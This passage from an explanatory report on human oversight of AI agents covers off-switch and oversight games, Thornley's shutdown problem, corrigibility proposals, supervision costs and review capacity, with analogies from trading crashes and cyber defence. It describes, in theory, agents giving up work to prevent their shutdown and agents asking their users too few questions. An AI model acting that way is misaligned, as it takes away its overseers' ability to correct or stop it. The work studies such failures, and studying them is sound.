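A reviewer often knows less than the agent about what an action will do. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that always asking can then give worse results than sometimes acting without asking, even if asking carries no penalty. In one example, a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows which version its code is for. All four combinations are equally likely. Code that matches the system has a payoff of 3 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0. Old code on the new system fails harmlessly, with a payoff of -1, while new code on the old system crashes the computer, with a payoff of -5.

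If the machine always asks but can't tell the user which code it has, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0. The average result is (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. If the machine runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75, because the user can now infer from being asked that the code is new.

This doesn't show that people should stop reviewing the old code. If the machine could show the user which code it had, the user could approve only the matching cases, for a result of (3 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2. More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that a machine able to pass on everything it has observed can leave the decision entirely to the person. Making prompts clearer may therefore help more than refining the policy for when to prompt. When communication is limited, however, they find that increasing it can sometimes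 lead the machine to defer less.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds an explicit cost of asking. Suppose a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. This is worth 430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is about to give way. The robot can detect a bad bracket with its sensors, but the operator knows only that there is a 30% chance of one. At those odds, the grab has an expected value of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so an operator who relies on them would approve it even if the robot asked. Asking costs 100 and would not change the decision, so the robot grabs the item without asking even when the bracket is bad, and the shelf collapses.

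The outcome changes if both sides understand a question to mean that the robot has found a problem. Because the robot is unsure of the operator's priorities, it thinks there is only a 50% chance that she would want to stop. When the bracket is bad, asking is still worth 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320. Since the bracket is bad 30% of the time, asking only in those cases gains 96 on average. But if the robot also asked about sound shelves, the operator could no longer take a question as a warning. Claude Code has much the same problem, since its users approve 97% of its prompts.

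Agents may be able to learn when to ask. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models an agent that chooses at each step whether to act or ask, while a person chooses whether to trust it or check. Overman and Bayati prove that if the agent gains from acting more independently, the person cannot lose by it. This holds when asking is a burden on the agent and when any change in either side's policy changes that side's payoff by the same amount as it changes one shared measure of success. They treat these conditions as instructions for whoever designs the rewards. A designer could follow them but leave harm to strangers out of the rewards, and the agent could then ask too few questions.

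They also trained two language models, each with 30 billion parameters, to play the two roles in simulated tasks such as granting guests access to a smart lock. The models learned to ask and check mainly at risky moments, which reduced safety violations. This suggests that models can learn to ask selectively, but the overseer in the experiment was a language model, which doesn't tire of prompts or take breaks as a person does.

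### Why patient agents are harder to shut down

When an agent asks a question, the burden falls on whoever is using it. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) describes an earlier burden, which arises when a developer tries to build an agent that is both useful and willing to shut down.

His example is an agent whose job is to discover facts. To be of much use, it should be patient enough to prefer finding 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 today. Suppose its operators plan to shut it down tomorrow morning, and it could prevent this by giving up today's research. It would find 50 facts if it allowed the shutdown, and none today but 101 tomorrow if it prevented it, so by its own preferences it should prevent it. A still more patient agent would give up even more than 50 facts today to do so.

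Thornley proves a general version of this result. It applies to agents that can rank any two outcomes, rank them consistently, and don't change a ranking when other options appear. They must also care only about how much they achieve at each step and when shutdown comes. Some of these agents would accept a loss to cause a shutdown rather than to prevent one, which is also a failure of control.

This difficulty lies in designing the agent, because an agent that leaves the button alone loses no time in everyday work. The developer can give up some of the agent's patience, and so some of its usefulness, or find a way to break one of the theorem's other conditions. Training agents to be neutral about how long they run, which Thorstad criticises, is an attempt to break the first of those conditions. The developer could also train the agent to dislike interfering with the button, but Thornley argues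 that nobody can yet confirm that such a dislike is strong enough or covers every method of interference.

The theorem doesn't establish how large the loss must be, and an agent that can't interfere doesn't pose this problem. But it shows why competition could matter at the design stage. Thornley notes that if developers can make agents accept shutdown only by making them less useful, some may choose usefulness instead.

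### Can a correctable agent perform just as well?

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) offers a way to avoid this trade-off. The method starts with an ordinary goal and lets the agent veto any change to itself, including shutdown, without penalty. An agent with this veto has no reason to put effort into disabling its off-switch. The method then scores each action by the long-run reward the agent would expect if it used the veto, whether or not it does, and adds a small bonus for not using it.

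Suppose the agent's task is worth 10 and unplugging the off-switch subtracts 1. Under the original goal, doing the task and vetoing shutdown scores 10, while unplugging the switch first scores 9. Under the new goal, with a bonus of 0.1, doing the task and accepting shutdown scores 10.1, doing it with the veto scores 10, and unplugging scores at most 9.1. The agent therefore does the task without unplugging the switch and accepts a shutdown if one comes.

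Hudson proves that the new goal doesn't reduce performance before the first correction. The agent maximizes only its immediate score, so it gains nothing by keeping itself running. But that score includes a long-run forecast, so the agent can still plan ahead, which seems to be how it avoids Thornley's trade-off. It may even do better than the original agent, since it puts no effort into resisting correction.

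The proof holds only if the original goal places no value on avoiding changes for their own sake. The agent must also lose nothing by rejecting a change, but lose something by blocking it in any other way. The rest of the world must not treat the agent differently because its goal has changed. Hudson expects correctable agents to benefit when this last condition fails, because people would be more willing to cooperate with them. The method also requires developers to give the agent a working veto and rely on training to keep the agent from using it. Hudson has tested the method only in small grid worlds, where the agents usually behaved as intended.

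*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves a different result, for an agent with five separate objectives: deferring to people, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The weights on the safety objectives are so large that no success at the task can make up for failing to defer. If the task could gain or lose up to 50, as in the worked example, the weight on deference would have to be more than 200 times the weight on the task.

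In a single-round game, Nayebi's agent always waits for approval, however unreliable the reviewer is. This stops it from overruling people it thinks are mistaken, but it also makes it ask when asking isn't worth it, because the model has no penalty for asking. With the 13.6% reviewer and a penalty of 1 per question, the agent's payoff in the worked example would be 4 + 0.68 − 1 = 3.68, compared with 4 for an agent that never asked.

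Nayebi also shows that correctability doesn't guarantee a good outcome. His proof that people benefit overall requires that shutting down is not harmful on average, and that the reviewer always stops an action when the evidence favors stopping. Anthropic's testers don't come close to meeting that second requirement. A later theorem extends the guarantees to agents that work over many steps and create other agents, and puts an upper limit on how often learned versions of the objectives would fail. It doesn't show that such an agent would be as fast or as useful as a less deferential rival.

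## Does the cost grow as AI gets faster and tasks get longer?

The worked examples above deducted a fixed amount for each question, but that amount may change as AI improves. If an agent does a day's work in ten minutes, an hour's wait for approval holds up six days' work. But a better agent should need less help. The cost grows if agents' speed rises faster than the human share of the work falls.

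### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law is a rule from computer engineering about jobs in which only one part gets faster. Suppose a share h of the original working time still needs a person, and a machine does the rest s times faster. The whole job speeds up by a factor of

1/(h + (1 − h)/s).

If a person must spend two hours of a 40-hour job answering questions and reviewing the result, h is 5%. A machine that works ten times as fast as a person does the other 38 hours' work in 3.8 hours, so the job takes 5.8 hours, a speed-up of 6.9. A machine that works a hundred times as fast finishes its part in 23 minutes, but the job still takes almost 2.4 hours, a speed-up of 16.8. The speed-up can't exceed 20 however fast the machine is, because the person still needs two hours.

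A rival system that does all 40 hours' work at machine speed, without human involvement, would take four hours with the tenfold machine, so the supervised job takes 1.45 times as long. With the hundredfold machine, the rival would take 24 minutes, and the supervised job takes almost six times as long. In general, the ratio is 1 + h(s − 1), so it grows with the machine's speed unless h falls.

However, supervision adds about the same number of hours in both cases, 1.8 with the slower machine and just under two with the faster one. A customer who wants one report by Friday would barely notice the delay, but a laboratory whose experiments each build on the last would finish only about a sixth as many as an unsupervised rival.

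These figures count only the time a person spends working, and waiting can add much more. In the lunch example, a 30-minute job took 85 minutes because the programmer was away, 2.8 times as long as necessary. An agent ten times faster could do the job in three minutes, but if it stopped to ask at the same point in the job, it would finish after 62.5 minutes, about 21 times as long as necessary.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the same effect in the company's own work. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. In the 40-hour example, the person's two hours make up 34% of the total time when the machine is ten times as fast and 84% when it is 100 times as fast.

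### How the human share could fall

The calculation changes a great deal if better AI needs less supervision.

| Human share of the original work | Speed-up with a tenfold machine | Speed-up with a hundredfold machine | Time taken with a hundredfold machine, relative to no human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 5.95 times |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 1.99 times |
| 0.5% | 9.6 | 66.9 | 1.5 times |

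To keep the ratio at 1.45 as the machine goes from ten to a hundred times human speed, the human share has to fall from 5% to about 0.45%. In the 40-hour job, that means cutting the person's time from two hours to 11 minutes.

One reason to expect such a fall is that task horizons are growing. A task horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system completes at a stated success rate. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives at least 16 hours for the later Claude Mythos Preview, and METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring horizons longer than that. METR estimated in January that the horizon had doubled about every three months since 2024.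 The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of about four months at an 80% success rate.

A system that fails half the time on tasks that take a person five hours still needs frequent checks. If we assume for simplicity that errors are equally likely at every point in a task, such a system could do only about four minutes' worth of human work before its chance of an error reached 1%. With a 16-hour horizon, it could do about 14 minutes' worth, so a user who accepts that risk could check about a third as often. If horizons and machine speed grew at the same rate, and each check took the same time, the human checking time per task would fall about as fast as the machine time, and the ratio between them would stay roughly constant.

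Batching questions also helps. If each answer takes half an hour, asking ten questions one at a time delays a job by five hours, while asking them all together delays it by half an hour. This works only if the agent can keep working on something else before it has the answers. A user can also run several agents, so that some work while others wait. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human labour.

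Running more agents reduces the time wasted on waiting, but it doesn't increase the human attention available. If supervising a job takes 5% of the time a person would need to do it, that person can supervise at most 20 times as much work as they could do alone. At OpenAI's ratio, a researcher who only supervised would have about 2.6 hours for each eight-hour day of agent work.

People can also do more of their oversight before the agent starts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Besides watching agents and reviewing their output, these developers set limits in advance and planned the work with the agent. They wanted oversight to be efficient more than perfect, and one shortcut was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct.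 Running automated tests is much faster than reading code, but tests catch only the errors that somebody wrote a test for.

Software is unusually well suited to this shortcut. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that programs can check an agent's code and that errors in it surface quickly, whereas a qualified practitioner has to assess legal work. The human share may therefore fall more slowly in law than in programming.

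### How much people intervene now

The most detailed public data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which measured the length of turns in Claude Code. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It then declined somewhat, possibly because the number of users had doubled and people had returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. The median stayed around 45 seconds throughout.

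The rise in turn length was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. But turn length is an awkward measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn. It is also not comparable with METR's horizons, which measure how long a task would take a person rather than how long the agent spends on it.

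Data from Anthropic's staff are more direct evidence about the human share. From August to December 2025, their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If human time fell in the same proportion, a 5% human share would become about 3%, and the ratio for a machine a hundred times faster would drop from about six to about four. However, Anthropic didn't report how long the interventions took, and it used Claude to judge how difficult the tasks were and whether they succeeded.

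Anthropic also found that as users gain experience, they shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. This shift removes most of the agent's waiting, but it may not save users much time if they have to keep watching the screen, and the data don't measure how closely they watched.

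Claude Code still asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while only 11% of stops were for approval or confirmation. This suggests that greater ability alone won't eliminate questions, since some are about what the user wants.

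Anthropic also examined its public programming interface, which other companies use to build agents. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because the classifier sometimes marked calls as having human involvement when they had none. Even with the lower percentage, a complex task can take more human time overall, because it usually requires many more calls.

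Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, so an agent that asked only about irreversible actions would interrupt its user far less than one that asked about everything. But about half the calls came from software engineering, and the irreversible share could be higher in other fields.

OpenAI found that people at its own research organisation intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's classifier judged success, and the analysis left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. An intervention might have been a one-line correction or an hour of debugging, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the work people did. It does show that AI able to do several hours' work often didn't do it unsupervised.

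### When output outgrows the reviewers

Even if an agent never stops to ask, somebody may need to review its work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests and 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

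The company reached its target after ten months. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

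At these rates, the number of pull requests with written human comments rose by about two-thirds, slightly more than the number of reviewers did, while the number with no human review rose roughly ninefold. Reviewers seem to have reached the limit of what they could examine properly, and the company let most of the additional work skip human review.

By a rough estimate, full human review would have limited the company to about half its eventual volume of pull requests, assuming every reviewer kept the same hours and spent as long on each one as before. The company avoided most of that loss by reducing human oversight. Pull requests labelled as AI-written still took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than comparable ones.

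He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. This measure is crude because it misses outages, security flaws and mistakes nobody has noticed. The study also covers only one company, which was enthusiastic about AI, and its developers chose when and how heavily to use the tools. It therefore can't show how much of the extra output AI caused, or that other firms would make the same trade.

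Human code review also shows signs of strain. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that human reviewers in leading open-source AI projects left fewer comments per line as the amount of code grew. They also quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the constraint as an inequality:

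V × L ≤ C,

where V is the number of items that need review in a given period, L is the reviewer time each one needs, and C is the reviewer time available. If V × L exceeds C, reviewers must either skip some items or examine them less thoroughly. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners whose promotions left them with fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

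If the workload grows by a fixed percentage each year and capacity grows by a fixed amount, the workload eventually exceeds capacity. With a workload growing by 30% a year and otherwise constant capacity, doubling the number of reviewers delays this by only 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in the workload delays it by only 11.4 years. The workload need never exceed capacity if capacity grows by at least the same percentage.

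Reviewers who use AI might achieve that, since their tools could improve as fast as the agents. Naito doubts it, because a fallible AI reviewer itself needs checking. He also argues that more accurate agents don't solve the problem, because people check less carefully when errors are rare. These concerns are reasonable, but an imperfect automated reviewer can still beat a person on some checks. Anthropic's classifier, for example, caught far more dangerous commands than its testers did.

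The model is theoretical, and its growth rates are assumptions. Naito designed it for patent offices, courts and academic journals, which cannot control how much people submit. A company can run fewer agents, so it doesn't have to exceed its reviewers' capacity. But it would then give up output that a less careful rival could still produce.

### Where to spend limited attention

Asking reviewers to check more can make the system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of reviews and then gets tired. Each further review lowers their chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. An automated guard scores 125 actions for risk and sends those above a threshold to the reviewer.

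| Reviews before fatigue begins | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed when the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, the guard let some dangerous actions through without review, but the reviewer caught enough of the others to more than make up for it. The result depends on the guard picking out the riskier actions reasonably well, and on the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed and did not measure. Anthropic's testers did become less attentive over a session, but they caught few dangerous commands even at the start. The percentages shouldn't guide real products, because the guard should have stopped or sent for approval two-thirds of the actions in Turan's test. In ordinary use, where most actions are harmless, the best share to send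 for approval would presumably be much lower.

The timing of reviews also matters. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, consider a person who can review a long job only a fixed number of times. They assume that the agent drifts further from what the person wants the longer it works alone, and that later reviews take more effort because there is more to read. Under these assumptions, the best schedule starts with reviews close together, and the gaps between them never shrink as the job goes on.

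They tested this on two tasks, each with ten stages and three reviews. One task was writing the related-work sections of 40 research papers. With no review, the average quality score was 3.93 out of 10. Reviews after stages 1, 4 and 9 raised it to 5.06. Reviews after stages 7, 8 and 9 did about as well (5.05) but required 60% more reading than that. Reviews after the first three stages raised the score to 4.86, with less than half the reading required for reviews after stages 1, 4 and 9.

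On the other task, building ten web pages, the work scored 7.74 with reviews after stages 1, 3 and 6, compared with 6.58 with the late reviews and 4.36 with none. Language models reviewed and judged the work in both experiments, and several of the differences between schedules were small. The evidence that some review helps is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular schedule.

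Failed agent runs give another reason to check early. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues traced the error in 95 failed runs back to its origin. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before it became visible was 67% of the run's length. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the failure, but the agents usually ignored it. A language model did the tracing. The sample includes only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents recover from early mistakes on their own.

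If this pattern holds more widely, the benefit of an early check grows with the length of the task. Wasting two-thirds of the work loses 20 minutes on a half-hour job and almost 11 hours on a 16-hour job. Reviewing a plan before a long job starts could therefore save time overall. Users reject Claude Code's plans far more often than its permission prompts, which suggests that they use plan reviews to correct it.

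Bodkin and colleagues propose a way to preserve human understanding when people can't review everything. An independent auditor would select a piece of AI research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, they would have to pause the work, and any release that depended on it, until they could. The time this takes depends mainly on how many pieces the auditor selects, so it needn't grow in proportion to the agents' output. But an audit may come after the agent has acted, so it can't replace asking a person before an irreversible action.

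## What happens where machines act faster than people can?

People can't approve each action when the chance to act passes in seconds. Stock trading and cyber defence faced this problem years before coding agents did, so they offer some evidence about which parts of correctability last when speed matters. In both fields, people have largely stopped approving individual actions. Instead, they set limits in advance and rely on a person or another machine to stop the system when something goes wrong.

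### How firms control automated trading

A large investor often gives a program a quantity to buy or sell and rules for doing it. The program divides the job into many small orders and sends them to an exchange. A person decides what to trade and how, but doesn't approve the individual orders.

Two kinds of automatic control partly replace that approval. An order limit checks each order before it reaches the exchange and can reject orders that have implausible prices or sizes, look like duplicates, or would put too much of the firm's money at risk. American rules have required brokers to run such checks since 2011. A trading halt suspends trading for a set time, usually because prices have moved too far or too fast. A halt by an exchange stops everyone from trading the product there, but a firm can also build a pause into its own system that stops only that firm.

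### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010), a report by staff of the two American market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, explains how it happened. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces the report's summary.

At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion in total. The program was set to target sales of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how fast it had to sell. It sold all the contracts in 20 minutes. The same company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many, using a mix of manual orders and programs that took price into account.

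High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very rapidly, probably bought the first contracts. They soon began reselling them, and the extra trading volume made the program sell faster. By 2:45 they were passing contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The high volume made the market look busy when there were hardly any other buyers left.

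At 2:45:28, after the price had fallen more than 5% in four and a half minutes, an automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover. No person could have diagnosed the problem and arranged a halt in the 15 seconds of the steepest fall.

The selling program kept running after the halt, until about 2:51. It had sold about 35,000 contracts before the halt, and it sold the other 40,000 mostly while prices were rising. The halt therefore seems to have worked by giving buyers time to return. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, argue for more use of short halts, followed by a coordinated reopening, so that traders can't profit by rushing ahead of each other. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a committee advising the regulators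 thought the five-second halt had worked well that day but might be too short if major news caused the fall.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a trading system failed at Knight Capital, a broker involved in about a tenth of American share trading. The system had no automatic stop. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight was installing new code on its order router, the program that splits up customers' orders and sends them to exchanges, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003.

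The new code reused a signal that had once switched on the old code. When customers' orders arrived with that signal, the eighth server kept sending out smaller orders even after it had filled them. The old code had once counted completed trades and stopped when an order was filled, but Knight had moved the counting function in 2005 without retesting the code. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

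Staff had chances to catch the problem. Knight's systems sent them 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

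Knight's engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading, and they had no clear guidance on when to disconnect it. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which activated the old code on those servers too.

If the unwanted positions grew evenly, they passed $2 million in under a second, and each minute of delay added about $148 million.

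| When the router stops | Time taken | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically, at $100 million of unwanted positions | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| When a person disconnects it promptly | 5 minutes | $51 million |
| When Knight actually stopped the orders | 45 minutes | $460 million |

The first two losses are calculated as if Knight had lost the same share of a smaller position. It might have lost a smaller share, since smaller positions are easier to sell.

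The safeguards Knight lacked wouldn't have slowed its trading much. The SEC thought that having a second technician check the installation could have prevented the episode. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. After it lost nearly $7.5 million in 2011 when another system traded on test data, Knight added controls to that system without considering whether others needed them. Knight's lack of safeguards looks more like neglect than a decision to give up control for speed.

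### How quickly intruders spread

In cyber defence, the attacker determines how quickly defenders must act. An intruder who breaks into one computer usually tries to reach others, and the security industry calls the time this takes "breakout time". The security company CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal intrusions at 29 minutes in 2025, which it describes as 65% faster than the year before. That implies about 48 minutes in 2024. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and in another intrusion data theft began within four minutes of entry.

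Some criminal groups specialise in breaking into systems and then hand over access to another group. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that, in investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, the median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The handover is faster because the first group increasingly installs the second group's software during the break-in. The second group may not act at once, so defenders may have longer than 22 seconds to respond. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that only 9% of the 2025 investigations involved such a handover.

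Many intruders also stay hidden for a long time. In Mandiant's cases, the median intrusion went undetected for 14 days, up from 11 the year before, and for espionage the median was 122 days. Defenders can't respond automatically in the first minute to a spy they haven't detected. Once they have detected an attack that is spreading, minutes can matter a lot. Both companies sell automated defence, so they have a reason to emphasise the fast cases.

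### What automated defence can do without approval

Microsoft Defender, a widely used security product, went through much the same change as Claude Code. When it finds a malicious file, it can wait for a person to approve the removal or remove the file at once. Microsoft first made approval the default. In 2020 it made automatic removal the default for new customers, and in 2021 it did the same for existing customers who had signed up to test new features.

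*Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* (2021), a post on Microsoft's blog, says that some customers who kept the old default "remained at high risk" while actions waited for approval. According to Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*, an action that nobody approves expires after seven days, and Defender then treats it as rejected. Seven days is about 350 times the average breakout time.

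The post also reports that customers using full automation had 40% more confidently identified malware removed than customers using less automation. Customers had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and the comparison doesn't count mistaken removals. But Microsoft says that before it changed the default, it had improved the product's accuracy and added a way to undo removals.

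Microsoft has since gone further with a feature called automatic attack disruption. Microsoft says that when Defender detects an attack by a human intruder, it immediately contains the affected computer and user accounts, blocking all the computer's incoming and outgoing communication. Containment needs no approval, even if the customer has chosen to require approval for removing files. Customers can exempt certain machines from automatic containment by turning off automated responses for them, though Microsoft advises doing this for only a limited number.

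Staff can reverse these actions once they have dealt with the attack, and Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains how to reconnect a computer or re-enable an account. For an office laptop, a mistaken containment might waste a morning, while a missed attack could destroy the company's data and, as Kutscher reports, its backups too, so it makes sense to act first and review afterwards. That makes less sense for a computer that a hospital needs during an operation, because reconnecting it can't undo harm to the patient. The customer has to decide how the system should treat such a machine when choosing the settings, perhaps months before an attack.

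### The CrowdStrike update

Fast automatic defence can itself cause damage. CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs deep inside Windows, where it can block malicious programs before they do harm but can also crash the whole computer.

In 2024, CrowdStrike sent customers new versions of its software and rapid updates containing data for detecting attackers' latest methods. It tried out new versions on its own computers first, then on those of early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes no staged release for the rapid updates, and lists one among the changes the company planned.

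At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty rapid update. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the update called for a comparison with a 21st value, but the software supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing one. CrowdStrike's automated check for faulty updates was also designed for 21 values, so it let the update through.

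CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then, the update had sent more than 8 million Windows computers into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. That is an average of over 100,000 a minute. The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown* reports that television stations went off air, air travel was disrupted and hospitals cancelled appointments.

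Withdrawing the update protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but it didn't repair those that had already crashed. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by the evening of 29 July, ten days later. The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the recovery was nearly complete by then.

CrowdStrike now releases rapid updates to larger and larger groups of computers, and waits between stages to look for problems. Customers can also choose when and where to install the updates. If the first group had contained 1% of the computers that crashed, and CrowdStrike had noticed the fault before updating the next group, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of 8 million.

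Staging leaves most customers without the latest protection for longer, which could matter a lot during a fast-moving attack. But the July update doesn't seem to have been urgent, even though CrowdStrike sent it through a fast channel built for urgent updates. The company sent it to collect data on possible new attack techniques, so waiting a few hours would probably have done its customers little harm.

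### Do limits and stops survive?

| Case | Time available | What people still decided | What stopped the system | What failure looked like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash | Seconds at the steepest point | How much to sell and by what rule | An automatic five-second halt | Prices collapsed because the rule left out price |
| Knight Capital | Under a second before the account passed its limit | When to disconnect the router | Staff, after about 45 minutes | Unwanted trades cost over $460 million |
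| Automatic containment | 29 minutes on average before an intruder spreads, 27 seconds at the fastest | Which machines to exclude and when to reconnect the others | Staff, by reversing the action | A false alarm could cut off an essential computer |
| CrowdStrike update | Too little to protect computers that received the update at once | Whether to release the update | Withdrawal after 78 minutes | Millions of computers crashed |

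It is fairly clear that in all four cases nobody approved each action as it took effect. It is less clear that advance limits and stops survive by themselves. Knight had a limit that couldn't stop anything, and CrowdStrike staged one kind of update but not the other. On the day of the flash crash, according to the regulators' report quoted by Benzinga, prices triggered the halt for the futures contract but none of the market-wide halts. The SEC later worked with exchanges on a halt for individual shares whose prices moved too far.

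Companies and regulators often added or strengthened these controls only after an expensive failure. But these cases probably make the controls seem to be missing more often than they are, because there is usually no public inquiry when an order limit blocks a bad trade.

Setting limits also requires more foresight than approving actions. Someone approving a sale can see the current price, but someone writing a rule has to imagine the conditions in which it will operate. The mutual fund's rule worked badly in a market with few buyers. Knight limited how far an order's price could be from the best available price, but the limit didn't cover orders that arrived before the market opened, including all 212 that caused the losses. Claude Code users who approve certain shell commands in advance take the same kind of risk, because they can't know every situation in which the agent will run them.

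Speed isn't always forced on people. A defender has little choice but to act fast when an intruder can spread in minutes, but nothing in the regulators' account suggests that the mutual fund had to sell everything in 20 minutes. The fund chose a program that could sell that quickly, which left people no time to intervene. Competition can explain why a high-frequency trader needs to react in a fraction of a second, but not why an investor with a day to spare would give up the chance to look at the price.

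### What is a stop worth when the harm takes seconds?

A stop prevents only the harm that would have happened after it. If a system does harm at a steady rate r and would otherwise run for a time T, stopping it after a time t prevents

r × (T − t).

Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute on average, so even a slow stop was worth having because it kept the losses from growing. CrowdStrike's withdrawal of its update similarly protected every computer that came online later. But if an intruder spreads in 27 seconds and a person takes five minutes to read the alert, the person can't prevent that first spread, though they may still be able to prevent the next one.

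A stop operated by a person is most useful against harm that continues or repeats. It is least useful against a single fast action, for which people have to rely on checks beforehand or on the ability to undo it.

Advance limits reduce r, for example by restricting how much a program can trade in a minute or how many computers can receive an update at once. They also give people more time to notice a problem. Automatic stops reduce t, but they react to a signal that someone chose beforehand, such as a falling price, and can't distinguish a fall caused by a malfunction from a reasonable response to bad news.

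Undoing the harm also has drawbacks. After the flash crash, the exchanges and an industry regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from the shares' prices just before. This protected many investors who had sold for almost nothing. But during the crash, firms didn't know which trades would stand. If the exchanges cancelled a firm's purchase of some shares but let its sale of the same shares stand, the firm would owe shares it didn't have. According to the regulators, firms considered this risk, among others, when deciding whether to keep trading. The prospect of cancellations may therefore have made the crash somewhat worse.

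### When stopping does harm

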